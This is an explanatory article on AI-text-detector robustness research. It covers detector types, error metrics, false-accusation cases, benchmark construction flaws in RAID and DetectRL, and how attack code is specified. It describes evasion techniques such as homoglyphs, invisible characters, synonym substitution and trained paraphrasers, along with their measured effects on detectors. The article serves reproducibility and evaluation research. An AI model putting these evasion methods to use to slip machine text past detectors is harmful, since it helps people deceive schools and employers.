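# Publishing attack code and data for text-detector robustness research: reproducibility and misuse

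## What text detectors do and what a robustness claim says

An AI text detector is a program that scores how likely it is that a text was written by a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Universities run detectors on student essays, and *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) lists content moderation and hiring among the other uses. Because people edit, translate and sometimes disguise machine-written text, researchers also alter machine-written passages systematically and measure how many the detectors still catch. A robustness claim states the result and the conditions under which it holds.

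Besides the paper itself, a reader checking a robustness claim needs the altered texts or the program that altered them, the detector, and the code that turned its scores into the reported percentages. Some of this material could also help people get machine-written text past detectors, so researchers have to decide how much of it to publish.

### How a detector arrives at a score

A detector takes in a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words and word fragments, and returns a score. Someone has to choose a threshold, and the detector flags every text that scores above it. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), a large benchmark of machine-written and altered texts, groups detectors into metric-based, neural and commercial ones.

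Metric-based detectors, also called zero-shot detectors, need no training on examples of human and machine writing. They use an existing language model, which assigns a probability to every possible next word, because machine-written text consists largely of high-probability words. The simplest one averages the logarithm of those probabilities over the whole text. DetectGPT, from 2023, makes small changes to the text and measures how far its log-probability drops. *Sem-Detect* (2026) explains that this drop tends to appear in machine text, while human text shows no such regular pattern. Fast-DetectGPT computes much the same quantity with less computation, and Binoculars compares the probabilities from two related models.

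These detectors need little setup and may work on untested generators, although *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) cites substantial drops in performance on new subject matter and rewritten text. A detector's name also doesn't specify which language model it runs on, and that choice can change the results. Shill and Nandi ran Fast-DetectGPT on several language models. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 38% of unaltered machine texts with the smallest model and 69% with a larger one.

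Trained classifiers (the neural group) learn the difference from labelled examples. A developer typically takes a smaller language model such as RoBERTa and trains it further on texts marked "human" or "machine". *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2026) describes these classifiers as performing exceptionally well when the test texts closely resemble the training texts. Dugan and colleagues tested a classifier trained only on output from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. It scored above 95% on GPT-2 text in five subject areas, but rarely above 60% on text from other models in the same areas.

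Commercial services such as GPTZero and Turnitin sell access to a detector without giving customers the model. Many use classifiers trained on output from several generators. The services differ in what they show customers. Turnitin returns a percentage and a copy of the text with suspect passages highlighted, and according to the University of Melbourne's *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool*, students there can see neither. The percentage is easy to misread. According to the university's *Advice for students regarding Turnitin and AI writing detection*, a score of 40% means that the tool attributes 40% of the text to AI, with a supposed confidence of 98%. The university says it is still seeking details of the tool's error rates and of how the company calculates that confidence.

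Watermarking is a separate method that works only with the cooperation of whoever runs the generator, because a watermark is a statistical signal that the generator adds to its own output. *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) reports that Gloaguen and colleagues tested several popular services in 2025 and found no strong evidence of watermarks. For most text, then, a detector can use only the words themselves.

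### What a false accusation costs

In November 2024 Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York with a diagnosis of autism, handed in a history essay that Turnitin scored as 100% AI-generated. His professor gave it a zero and reported him, and the university put a violation on his record. His parents ran the essay through two other detectors, and both put the chance of AI authorship at 0%. Newby sued, and in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, the judge, Marber (2026), annulled the finding and ordered the university to clear his record. Marber held that the charge had no valid basis, since a later email from the professor undermined it, and that the process was unfair, because the university had ignored the other two detector results and the official who issued the decision also handled the appeal. The ruling did not find that Newby had not used AI, although CBS News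 reported that it did in *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins*. The family spent over $100,000 on the case, according to Dagens PS's *Skolan sade att jag AI-fuskade*, a Swedish article that draws on The Times of London.

Bergin (2025) reported in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* that Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 misconduct referrals in 2024, about 90% of them over AI. The university called the figures "substantially overstated" but confirmed that it had dismissed around a quarter of all referrals. One nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her, with "results withheld" on her transcript while she applied for graduate jobs. The university stopped using Turnitin's detector in March 2025. These figures don't give the detector's error rate, because they don't show how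 many legitimate essays passed without a flag. But the harm to wrongly accused students explains why researchers insist on measuring detection at a low false-alarm rate.

### Threshold, FPR, TPR and AUROC

Suppose a researcher scores 1,000 human texts and 1,000 machine texts, and sets the threshold so that exactly ten human texts score above it. The false positive rate (FPR), the share of human texts that the detector wrongly flags, is 1%. If 700 machine texts score above the threshold, the true positive rate (TPR), the share of machine texts that the detector correctly flags, is 70%.

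The AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random machine text scores higher than a random human text, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. In this example, the 1,000 machine texts and 1,000 human texts form a million pairs. The 700 flagged machine texts score higher than nearly all the human texts, so the machine text scores higher in about 700,000 pairs. If the other 300 each score higher than half of the human texts, that adds another 150,000 pairs, and the AUROC is about 0.85.

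The researcher then paraphrases the machine texts and scores them again, using the same threshold. Only 640 score above it. But the other 360 have moved up close to the threshold, and each now scores higher than 800 human texts on average. The total for all the machine texts is about 928,000 wins.

| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Human texts flagged (of 1,000) | 10 | 10 |
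| FPR | 1% | 1% |
| Machine texts flagged (of 1,000) | 700 | 640 |
| TPR | 70% | 64% |
| AUROC | about 0.85 | about 0.93 |

The attack raises the detector's AUROC but lowers its TPR, so sixty more machine texts go undetected. Shill and Nandi found a similar pattern when they paraphrased machine texts and scored them with Binoculars. The AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.935, while the TPR at 1% FPR fell from 74% to 68%. The TPR is the relevant measure for someone who has to act on individual flags.

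The 1% FPR is imprecise because, with 1,000 human texts, the threshold depends on the ten or so highest scores. A fresh sample could easily give an FPR of 0.5% or 1.5%. The rate also covers only unaltered human texts, but people run their own writing through grammar tools and paste it from programs that leave invisible characters behind. Shill and Nandi also applied their attacks to human texts. Paraphrasing raised the share of human texts that Binoculars flagged at the same threshold from 1% to 14%. Inserting invisible characters raised the share flagged using the simple average of log-probabilities to 98%.

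### Four families of attack

In this literature, an attack is any change to a text, or to how it is produced, that may alter a detector's verdict while leaving the text usable. It does not have to involve bad intent. For example, the attacks in RAID include using British spelling.

Character changes swap letters for look-alikes or add invisible characters. In Shill and Nandi's tests, invisible characters cut one RoBERTa classifier's true positive rate from 23% to zero, but cleaning the text before scoring it (normalization) restored all nine detectors to their earlier performance.

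Word substitution replaces some words with synonyms, which no cleaning step can undo. It lowered Binoculars from 74% to 30% but affected the trained classifiers much less.

In a paraphrase attack, another language model rewrites whole sentences or passages. A single pass through DIPPER, a paraphraser from 2023, now reduces most detectors' performance only slightly. However, Shill and Nandi cite a 2026 result in which Ranganath and Ramesh trained a paraphraser specifically to evade detection and reduced the average true positive rate (TPR) to 0.1%.

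Changes in generation alter the model that writes the text or how it picks words, rather than editing the finished text. Dugan and colleagues found in 2024 that a penalty on repeated words lowered detector accuracy by up to 38 points. In 2026, Shill and Nandi found that, for eight of the nine detectors they tested, the choice of generator and its settings changed the AUROC more than any attack on the finished text did. However, their test texts date from 2024, and the hardest cases came from older models that few people would use today.

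The families are not defined by how much the attacker knows. Dugan and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows nothing about the detector and gets one try. An adaptive attacker designs or tunes the attack against the particular detector under test. A detector that withstands the first kind of attack may fail against an adaptive one.

### What it takes to check a claim

Reproduction means rerunning a study's original artifacts, which are the things besides the paper that a check requires, such as data, code, weights or logs. Replication means testing the claim again with a new implementation or new data. Shill and Nandi replicated their own study on DetectRL, a second collection with different subject areas, generators and attack programs, and found the same main pattern. Other researchers cannot yet reproduce either the original study or the replication, because Shill and Nandi promise to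 release their code and data only after a venue accepts the paper.

A result can be reproducible and still be wrong. While preparing DetectRL, Shill and Nandi found that a third of the records labeled "human" in one ready-made evaluation set contained machine text. Anyone who reran an earlier experiment on that set would have reproduced the error along with the numbers.

To check every part of a claim such as "this detector catches 90% of paraphrased text at a 1% false positive rate (FPR)", someone outside the project would need the following.

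- The human texts behind the 1%, with a record of which ones set the threshold and which ones tested it. Shill and Nandi used half for each purpose.
- The machine texts before paraphrase, with the generator's name and version, the prompts and the generation settings.
- The perturbed dataset, meaning the paraphrased texts exactly as the detector received them. Even their length matters: Fast-DetectGPT's TPR on unparaphrased text fell from 72% to 32% when Shill and Nandi cut the texts to 50 words.
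- The attack code, with the paraphraser's weights, settings and random seeds, and any rule for throwing out failed paraphrases.
- The detector's weights, or the underlying language models if it is metric-based. For a commercial service the nearest substitute is the version, the date of the test and a log of what the service returned.
- The training script and training data of a trained detector, which would show whether it had already learned from the same paraphraser or the same texts.
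- The normalization code, or a statement that there was none.
- The threshold as a number, and the rule that produced it. Dugan and colleagues tuned theirs to an FPR of 5%, so their percentages do not compare directly with results at 1%.
- The scoring code, including its treatment of texts that the detector could not score and its method for confidence intervals.
- The raw score of every text, and the software versions that produced it.

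Different checks need different items from the list. A reader can recompute the 90% and the 1% from the raw scores and labels alone. With the weights and the perturbed dataset, a reader can run the detector and confirm that it gives those scores. Testing whether the claim holds for essays or news articles outside the original study requires paraphrasing those texts by the same method, and running the attack code is by far the most reliable way to do that.

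The artifacts that let others check a robustness claim may also help someone evade a detector in use. A program that paraphrases a new test set will also paraphrase a student's essay, and anyone with the detector's weights and threshold can privately test rewrites until one scores below the threshold. Dugan and colleagues thought it would be difficult to attack an arbitrary detector without knowing its type or training data, because detectors differ so much in their weaknesses. They expected adversaries to work out what the training data was or query the detector repeatedly. A full release of artifacts would save adversaries much of that work.

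Secrecy also does harm, partly to the people whom detectors accuse. Newby's family countered Turnitin's score of 100% with two scores of 0% from other programs, and the ruling records no attempt to establish which was right.

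## Perturbed datasets: how they are built and what publishing them reveals

A perturbed dataset is a collection of finished texts, so anyone can read it and run a detector on it without the attack code or the models that generated the texts. Outside readers have found wrong labels and leftover chatbot phrases that no table of results would have shown, and have used the data to answer questions that its makers had not asked.

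### Building RAID

RAID was the largest public collection of machine-written text when Dugan and colleagues released it in 2024. They started with about 2,000 human-written documents from each of eight sources: abstracts of scientific papers, book summaries, BBC news articles, poems, recipes, Reddit posts, film reviews and introductions to Wikipedia articles. The film reviews fell short of that number, and the finished dataset has 14,971 human documents.

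Most of the source texts are too old to have been written with a chatbot. The news articles, for example, come from a 2006 collection, and the film reviews from one published in 2011. The abstracts are an exception. Dugan and colleagues kept only those from 2023 or later so that the generators could not have memorized them, but ChatGPT was already public by then. Gritsai, Voznyuk and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are AI Detectors Good Enough?* that nobody can be as confident that recent texts were written by humans as they can be with older ones. Some of RAID's "human" abstracts may therefore contain machine-written passages.

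Next, Dugan and colleagues wrote a prompt for each human document, using only its title. Chat models received an instruction to write, say, a news article with that title. Base models, which continue whatever text they receive, got an opening line that made the title look like the start of a web page. The researchers revised these templates over two rounds, each time reading ten outputs per model in every subject area to check for endless repetition or comments about the task. They reduced both problems but could not eliminate them.

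A title gives a model little information about the text it belongs to. One Reddit post in RAID, titled "VW album track list/lyric sheet inquiry?", is about a record by the band Vampire Weekend. From the same title, GPT-2 wrote about an album called "Volkswagen", Mistral's chat model about the Velvet Underground, and MPT about a band named Volcano Witch. The prompts also set no length, and the human texts average 379 tokens while the GPT-3 texts average 186. A classifier trained on such data could learn to use length or subject matter, as well as style, to identify generated text.

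Dugan and colleagues used eleven generators: GPT-2, GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4, two Cohere models, the base and chat versions of Mistral and MPT, and the chat version of Llama 2. They also varied the decoding settings, which control how a model picks each word. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable word, while random sampling draws words in proportion to their probability. Either can run with a penalty on repeated words. The six models with downloadable weights ran under all four combinations. The five commercial models lacked the same penalty, so they ran only under the two combinations without one. This produced 34 machine texts for every human document.

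Dugan and colleagues then applied eleven attacks: paraphrase, synonym substitution, British spelling, common misspellings, deleted articles, extra paragraph breaks, extra spaces, altered capitals, look-alike letters, invisible characters and changed digits. An attack is supposed to leave the text usable, but changing digits can make a text unusable, for example by giving a recipe the wrong quantities. Finally, they removed the prompts and failed generations, and balanced the dataset so that each human document has exactly one counterpart for every combination of model, setting and attack.

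The totals show which texts they attacked:

- 14,971 human documents × 34 machine texts each = 509,014 machine texts
- 509,014 machine texts + 14,971 human texts = 523,985 texts before any attack
- 523,985 texts × 12 versions (the original and eleven attacked ones) = 6,287,820 texts

The last figure exactly matches the total that Dugan and colleagues report. If they had attacked only the machine texts, the total would be 6,123,139. So the human texts have attacked versions too, which is easy to miss. In *GenAI Content Detection Task 3*, a later account of RAID, Dugan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) mention attacks only on the machine-written documents.

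Shill and Nandi used 1,440 human documents from RAID, along with all eleven altered versions of each, for their false-alarm tests two years later. Because RAID included the attacked human texts, they didn't need to rerun the attacks.

### Wrong labels and leftover phrases in DetectRL

DetectRL, another benchmark from 2024, covers four subject areas and four generators. Each record in its source files contains a human document, a machine document and six attacked versions of each. The release also includes ready-made training and evaluation sets. The labelling error that Shill and Nandi found affects two of these sets. In one evaluation set, 336 of the 1,008 "human" records contain machine text, and in the corresponding training set, 10,847 of 32,574 do.

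Shill and Nandi confirmed the error by matching the records to the source files and comparing short sequences of characters. The source files had the correct labels, so the error arose when the sets were assembled. The share of mislabeled records is almost exactly one third in both sets, which suggests a fault in a script rather than scattered mistakes.

An error of this size invalidates any score at a fixed false positive rate. A perfect detector would score every machine text above every human text. On the faulty evaluation set, a threshold with an apparent FPR of 1% would let about ten "human" records score above it, and those ten would be the highest-scoring of the 336 mislabelled machine texts. If the 336 resemble the other machine texts, only about 3% of the correctly labelled machine texts would also score above the threshold, so the perfect detector's TPR would be about 3% and its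 AUROC about 0.83.

Dingfelder and Riess (2025), in *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper*, had already found a different fault in DetectRL. While reading the machine texts, they noticed phrases that chatbots put around an answer, such as an announcement that the requested abstract follows, or a refusal to write a fake review. Search patterns they built from these phrases matched 20,325 of the 56,000 machine-written entries, including 98.5% of the texts by Claude Instant, an early Anthropic model, but only 2% of those by ChatGPT. The counts are somewhat too high because a few patterns also match ordinary uses of words such as "review".

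A classifier trained on this data can learn to rely on the phrases instead of the writing style. To test this, Dingfelder and Riess trained a RoBERTa classifier on the Claude portion, where it reached 99.9% accuracy. When they then put a typical chatbot opening in front of 560 human texts, the classifier labelled 492 of them as machine-written. The same kind of classifier trained on a cleaned version of the data mislabelled only 16.

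That experiment shows that someone could get an innocent text flagged by adding a single phrase, but not that the phrases inflated published results. Another test by Dingfelder and Riess suggests that the phrases have little effect on how well a classifier handles unfamiliar text. They trained one classifier on Claude's original abstracts and another on the same abstracts with the phrases removed, then tested both on other subjects and generators. The classifier trained on the original abstracts had an AUROC of 0.88, whether or not the test texts had been cleaned, and the one trained on cleaned abstracts had an AUROC of about 0.85. So cleaning the training data did not help the classifier generalize. Dingfelder and Riess did not rerun the full DetectRL benchmark, so it is still unclear how much its original scores depend on the phrases.

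The researchers have published the cleaned dataset. They did most of the cleaning with search patterns, but for difficult cases they told GPT-4.1 mini to remove the unwanted phrases and leave everything else unchanged. A few of the texts labelled "Claude" or "PaLM" may therefore carry slight traces of GPT-4.1 mini.

### Accidental cues in other collections

To assess dataset quality, Gritsai and colleagues sampled 1,000 texts from each of the datasets behind eight research papers and seven competitions, not including RAID or DetectRL. In one test they replaced many of the words with synonyms, and in another they shuffled the sentences. They measured how far each change shifted the texts' embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning. They reasoned that in a good dataset the human and machine texts should shift similarly. A third test compared a geometric property of the texts.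 They concluded that every dataset failed in some way.

This verdict is less damning than it sounds, because Gritsai and colleagues set no pass mark for the tests, and human and machine texts might react differently simply because the two kinds of writing differ. The detector scores they report are also hard to interpret. On a set of scientific excerpts, a newly trained classifier had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed texts and false alarms, with 1 as the best value) of 0.97, while Binoculars scored 0.33. But they ran Binoculars on a much smaller language model than the pair it normally uses, so its low score may be due more to that substitution than to the dataset.

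*HACo-Det* (2025), a collection of texts with mixed human and machine authorship, reports that a manual check of its human material found unsuitable documents in every source. These included sports reports made up largely of names, stories with readers' comments attached, papers full of formulas and pages with stray web code. The project discarded any generated text that was shorter than the original, so length alone could help a classifier tell human and machine text apart.

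In the more recent *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues trained classifiers on 30 measurable features of a text, such as vocabulary variety and ease of reading, using data from two 2025 competitions. The best F1 scores were 0.97 on one dataset and 0.80 on the other, close to the leading entries. Performance dropped substantially when they tested the classifiers on different subjects or generators. The features that mattered most also differed between the two datasets.

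One possible explanation is where the human texts came from. In the first dataset, many came from fiction, and others from people who had deliberately disguised their style. In the second, they came from sites such as Wikipedia, Reddit and WikiHow. A classifier may do well on the first by learning to recognize old novels. Pudasaini and colleagues studied classifiers that use a fixed list of features, so their result may not fully apply to larger neural detectors, but those train on the same kinds of data and could pick up similar cues.

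### Why the generator mix changes the score

Even with correct labels and clean texts, most detectors' scores depend more on which models wrote the dataset's machine text than on any attack. In Shill and Nandi's tests on RAID's unaltered texts, Binoculars separated ChatGPT text from human text perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. On text that MPT had produced by random sampling, its AUROC was 0.430, which is worse than guessing. Synonym substitution, the attack that hurt Binoculars most, lowered its overall AUROC by only 0.181. The only exception was a RoBERTa classifier, whose AUROC fell by 0.705 when invisible characters were added to the text.

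Binoculars and other metric-based detectors identify machine-generated text by its predictable wording, but generators differ widely in how predictable their text is. Dugan and colleagues measured the perplexity of RAID's texts, which is low when a language model can easily predict the words. It averaged 3.4 for ChatGPT, 9.1 for human writers and 14.0 for the base version of MPT. MPT's texts are less predictable than human ones by this measure, so these detectors will tend to score them as human.

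A benchmark's overall score is an average over its generators, so it depends on how many texts its makers take from each. RAID has four texts per human document from each downloadable model and two from each commercial one, so the downloadable models wrote 71% of its machine texts. Because Dugan and colleagues published a score for each generator, readers can recalculate the average for other mixes without changing the thresholds, which depend only on the human texts. The table gives the TPR at a 5% FPR for unattacked text, from tests in late 2023 and early 2024.

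| Machine texts in the average | Binoculars | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| RAID's own mix | 79.6% | 66.5% |
| All eleven generators, equally weighted | 83.4% | 68.9% |
| Only the six chat models, equally weighted | 91.2% | 91.9% |
| Only the base versions of GPT-2, Mistral and MPT, equally weighted | 58.8% | 30.8% |

The detectors are the same in every row, but Binoculars' score varies by more than 30 points depending on the mix. Binoculars is well ahead on RAID as published, but GPTZero is slightly better on chat models, which most people use. The headline score comes from the first row, though someone choosing a detector for student essays would care mainly about the third. Two papers that both report "90% detection" may have tested very different things, and readers can't tell unless the papers also give the generators, the decoding settings and the share of each.

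### What prevents an exact rebuild

If RAID has faults or becomes outdated, it can no longer be regenerated with exactly the same models. Dugan and colleagues collected its GPT-3 texts on November 1 and 2, 2023, and OpenAI had withdrawn the model by January 4, 2024. The researchers noted that the withdrawal prevented them from adding new subject areas with the same set of generators. Cohere did not give its models version numbers, so a request to the same service today may reach a different model.

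Dugan and colleagues' records also contain small inconsistencies. They name one version of GPT-3 in a table and another in the description of the model. They say the news articles come from the BBC, but the software's download page lists the New York Times. Someone rebuilding the dataset from the description would have to check the texts to find out which news source is correct.

RAID's documentation is still better than that of many earlier datasets. Dugan and colleagues complain that some of these did not even record the decoding strategy, though their own records also have a gap because Cohere would not explain how its penalty on repeated words worked. Even with complete records, random sampling produces a different text each time unless the software, hardware and random seed all match. The computing required is another barrier, as the downloadable models alone took nearly 15,000 hours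 on high-end graphics processors.

A research team may not have the legal right to redistribute the human texts in its dataset, because news articles, poems and Reddit posts generally belong to the people or companies that published them. It can publish links or identification numbers instead, but then the dataset shrinks whenever somebody deletes a page.

A dataset's name may not identify its contents. The 2024 paper gives RAID's size as over 6 million texts. In their competition report a year later, Dugan and colleagues describe it as having over 10 million, although the human documents and generators they list there still come to 6,287,820 texts with the attacks included. They separately released an extra file containing Python code and German and Czech news, which may account for some of the difference. When researchers write only that they "used RAID", readers can't tell which files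 they used.

For these reasons, the saved texts are often the only exact record of an experiment. They are less useful for evasion than the code that produced them, because a student can't run an essay through a file of altered recipes and film reviews. The file pairs each original text with its altered versions, so a skilled person could use it to train a new paraphraser, but that takes far more work than running a finished program.

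### Newer generators

Dugan and colleagues expected RAID to become outdated and planned occasional updates, but warned that each update would require rerunning every detector. Dingfelder and Riess suggested regenerating DetectRL with current models. More recent projects have mostly built new datasets instead.

*C-ReD* (2026) is a Chinese-language benchmark based on prompts from real users. Its generators include DeepSeek-V3, Doubao 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o. It also includes text from GPT-3.5 Turbo. RAID's older ChatGPT texts came from the same model family, so researchers can compare the two datasets on at least that family, though in different languages.

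*Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) covers three generations of language models, used both to write text and, when prompted, to detect generated text. Averaged over all detectors, the F1 score was 74% on text by Llama 3.3 70B and 64% on text by Claude Opus 4.7, the hardest to classify. The middle generation of detectors scored about 54% on text from its own and the previous generation, but 49% on text from the newest generation. The oldest detectors did poorly on everything. The choice of detector mattered more than the choice of generator. This is compatible with Shill and Nandi's finding, because they compared the effect of generators with the effect of attacks, not with differences between detectors.

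A third project calls the two labels, human and machine, into question. *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark for Multi-Granularity AI-Text Detection* (2026) starts with a human text and makes it more like machine writing in six steps. Claude Haiku's accuracy as a detector on reports fell from 96% for the untouched human versions to 41% at the last step. On scientific abstracts, its accuracy was only 53% even before the first change. Such data is closer to how many people now write, but it makes a "true positive" harder to define, because someone has to decide how much machine editing turns a human text into a machine one.

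## Attack code: what a written description leaves out

Researchers usually refer to an attack by a short name, such as "homoglyph" or "paraphrase". Each name covers many possible programs, so two papers can use the same name for attacks that change texts in quite different ways. The code removes this ambiguity because it specifies everything the program does, including details its writers thought too minor to mention.

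### Two homoglyph attacks

Homoglyphs are characters that look alike, such as the Latin and Cyrillic versions of the letter "a". RAID's homoglyph attack only replaces letters with look-alikes. Shill and Nandi found that DetectRL's version also replaces words.

This matters when someone cleans the text. After Shill and Nandi converted the look-alikes in RAID back to ordinary letters, their nine detectors caught between 86% and 104% as many machine texts as before the attack. On DetectRL, the same cleaning restored detection to only 16% to 91% of its earlier level, because it could not recover the original words. An average of the two sets of results would not describe either attack. When Shill and Nandi compared Fast-DetectGPT's results on the two collections, they left the DetectRL homoglyph entries blank.

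*DetectRL* (Wu, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) describes its small edits by naming three published programs: DeepWordBug for changes to characters, TextFooler for words and TextBugger for sentences. It gives the settings in an appendix. The sentence label can mislead readers, because the toolkit used to run all three programs lists TextBugger's changes as inserting, deleting, swapping and substituting characters.

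The benchmark's multilingual successor, *DetectRL-X* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), uses a different set of eight attacks. The 2024 version counts asking a language model to polish a text as a paraphrase attack. The 2026 version treats polishing as ordinary editing and gives polished human text a third label, separate from "human" and "machine". A detector could therefore be "robust to paraphrase" on the 2026 version without facing polishing as an attack, as it would on the 2024 version.

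The reported effects of paraphrasing also differ. Shill and Nandi found that a single pass through DIPPER lowered Binoculars' true positive rate on RAID by six points. In DetectRL-X, four kinds of paraphrase lowered Binoculars' F1 score from 0.60 to 0.41, with the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate. But DetectRL-X also covers eight languages and newer generators and uses a different measure, so the two results don't show how much of the difference comes from the paraphrasers.

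### The four parts of an attack

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, introduced a toolkit that reimplements 16 published attacks on language-processing models, most of them classifiers. They complained that copying an earlier attack was slow and error-prone without its source code, and that small details missing from papers made exact replication difficult. Their toolkit builds every attack from four parts:

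- The goal function decides whether the attack has succeeded, for example by checking whether the classifier now gives the wrong label.
- The constraints rule out unacceptable changes, such as those that alter the meaning or introduce grammatical errors.
- The transformation produces possible changes, such as a list of synonyms for each word.
- The search method decides which of these changes to try, usually by querying the classifier again and again.

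Their example is a classifier that judges whether a film review is favourable. It rated "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence, but after TextFooler replaced "perfect" with "spotless", it rated the sentence as negative with 100% confidence. The goal was any label other than "positive". The transformation supplied "spotless" as a near-synonym, which met the constraints because it was close enough in meaning and the same part of speech. The search method ranks the words by their importance to the classifier and replaces them in that order until the label changes.

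An attack on a text detector can work the same way, with a score below the threshold as its goal. RAID's attacks are simpler because Dugan and colleagues assumed an attacker with only one try. Their programs have no goal function and do not search for changes that lower a particular detector's score. They alter the text and stop, even if every detector would still flag the result.

TextFooler needs a classifier to query. A full description of texts it has altered should name that classifier, because a different one could have led to different substitutions.

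### Details that change the result

The reported share of the text that an attack changes can be misleading. Dugan and colleagues set the share separately for each attack, from 5% to 100% of the possible changes, after reading samples to see how noticeable the changes were. Their synonym program was nominally set to replace half the words, but Shill and Nandi found that it had changed a median of 21%, perhaps because many words had no acceptable replacement. Someone who followed the paper's figure and replaced half of all words would be running a much heavier attack.

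The source of the replacements matters too. Dugan and colleagues had planned to use a published synonym algorithm, but found its suggestions poor and easy to spot, so they wrote their own version. The term "synonym substitution" would cover both algorithms. With paraphrase, the replacements depend on the rewriting model and the number of passes. Shill and Nandi used a single pass, and cite a 2025 study by Zha and colleagues in which detectors failed under repeated paraphrasing.

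The description of a search-based attack also needs to state how many queries the attack makes. In tests on short film reviews, TextFooler queried the classifier an average of 77 times per text, while an older program, GeneticAttack, needed more than 3,000 queries under the same constraints. A success rate that depends on thousands of queries is weak evidence of what an attacker could do with only a few.

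The random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, has less effect on an average over thousands of texts, but it determines how each text is altered. Some letters have several look-alikes, and RAID's program chooses among them at random. Shill and Nandi's cleaning table covered only one of the two look-alikes for capital "I", so whether a text returned exactly to its original form, as only 31% did, depended partly on that choice.

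The RAID paper is careful, but it describes one attack inconsistently. The main text describes adding spaces between characters, while the appendix describes adding extra spaces between words. These changes would give a detector very different input, since only the first breaks words into separate letters. Shill and Nandi's account of the dataset agrees with the appendix.

Morris and colleagues compared their toolkit's results with those in the original papers and found some large differences. The table shows four of the comparisons. "LSTM" and "BERT" are the types of language model under attack.

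| Attack and test | Success rate in the original paper | Success rate in TextAttack |
|---|---|---|
| GeneticAttack, LSTM, long film reviews | 97.0% | 73.0% |
| BAE, LSTM, long film reviews | 73.2% | 88.8% |
| PSO, BERT, pairs of sentences | 78.9% | 91.8% |
| TextFooler, BERT, news topics | 86.7% | 79.5% |

Morris and colleagues could explain several of the changes. Their version of GeneticAttack came from a later, faster program with stricter language checks, and it changed only 4.0% of the words instead of 14.7%. PSO had more synonyms to choose from. For BAE, the classifiers differed because they were trained with different word representations. The film-review tests used only 100 texts, since some attacks took more than four days to process 1,000. For GeneticAttack, a sample of that size has a margin of error of about nine points, too small to account for a 24-point drop.

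### What happened when the checks became stricter

An attack that ruins the text has not really succeeded, so an attack's success rate depends on how strictly someone checks the altered text. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) tested whether two leading synonym attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, preserved meaning and grammar as their developers claimed. The attacks targeted classifiers that labeled reviews or the relationship between two sentences, not AI-text detectors.

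The researchers ran the attacks on 1,000 texts from each of several datasets and asked people whether the altered text kept the original meaning, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). They wanted an average of at least 4. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, and GeneticAttack's 2.70. In one case, TextFooler changed "surprisingly romantic ride" to "surprisingly sappy motorbike". A grammar checker found more errors after the attack in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's.

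*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, the 2018 paper that introduced GeneticAttack, reported that people found its altered texts similar to the originals. Morris and colleagues argued that asking people about similarity is too lenient a test, because two sentences that differ by only a few words can seem similar even if their meanings are different. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) found that most of the attacks it examined fooled classifiers but often produced unnatural language or changed which label was correct.

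Morris and colleagues then built a stricter version of TextFooler. They kept its search method, raised the required similarity for both words and sentences, and added the grammar checker. They used human ratings to choose the new thresholds.

| Test data | TextFooler's success rate | With stricter checks | Meaning rating before | Meaning rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
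| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 94.5% | 7.2% | – | – |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 95.1% | 14.8% | – | – |

Attack success fell by at least 71 percentage points on every dataset. The check on the meaning of individual words caused most of the drop. Removing it raised success on the long film reviews from 13.9% back to 87.1%, while removing the grammar check raised it to only 15.0%. A paper that describes its attack as "synonym substitution with a similarity check" omits the most important number, the threshold for that check.

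Morris and colleagues also questioned the ranking of the two attacks. TextFooler's developers had reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack's. When both search methods were given the same constraints, GeneticAttack's succeeded slightly more often, at 95.0% against 91.1% under the original checks and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones. TextFooler's apparent advantage had come from looser checks. The evidence that GeneticAttack's search is better is weaker, because Morris and colleagues report TextFooler's success rate on the same short reviews as 86.6% in one place and 91.1% in another, a larger difference than the one between the two search methods.

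These results don't show that detectors are safe from synonym attacks. Detectors respond to different features of a text, and the right constraints depend on what the attacker wants. A spammer may accept clumsy sentences that a student would not hand in. But the study casts some doubt on automatic measures of meaning. Shill and Nandi say RAID's synonym attack preserves meaning because the altered texts scored 0.92 for similarity to the originals. Morris and colleagues needed a score of 0.98 before their judges generally agreed that the meaning was the same. The scores may come from different models, so they are not directly comparable, but asking people to rate a sample of the RAID texts would be a better test.

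### Running old attacks on new texts

A perturbed dataset lets researchers compare a new detector fairly with an old one by testing both on the same altered texts. But they have to apply the attack again to learn how it affects texts on other subjects, in other languages or from newer generators.

Shill and Nandi did this with invisible characters. DetectRL has no such attack, so they applied RAID's method to 1,440 human and 720 machine documents from DetectRL. They had set each detector's threshold to flag about 1% of unaltered human texts. The table shows how many human texts the detectors flagged after the attack.

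| Detector | RAID | DetectRL |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 98% | 100% |
| Binoculars | 62% | 31% |
| Lastde | 10% | 68% |

Under the same attack, Binoculars looked twice as bad on RAID as on DetectRL, and Lastde, another metric-based detector, had a moderate problem on DetectRL but a severe one on RAID. Testing on only one dataset would not have shown how much these figures depend on the texts.

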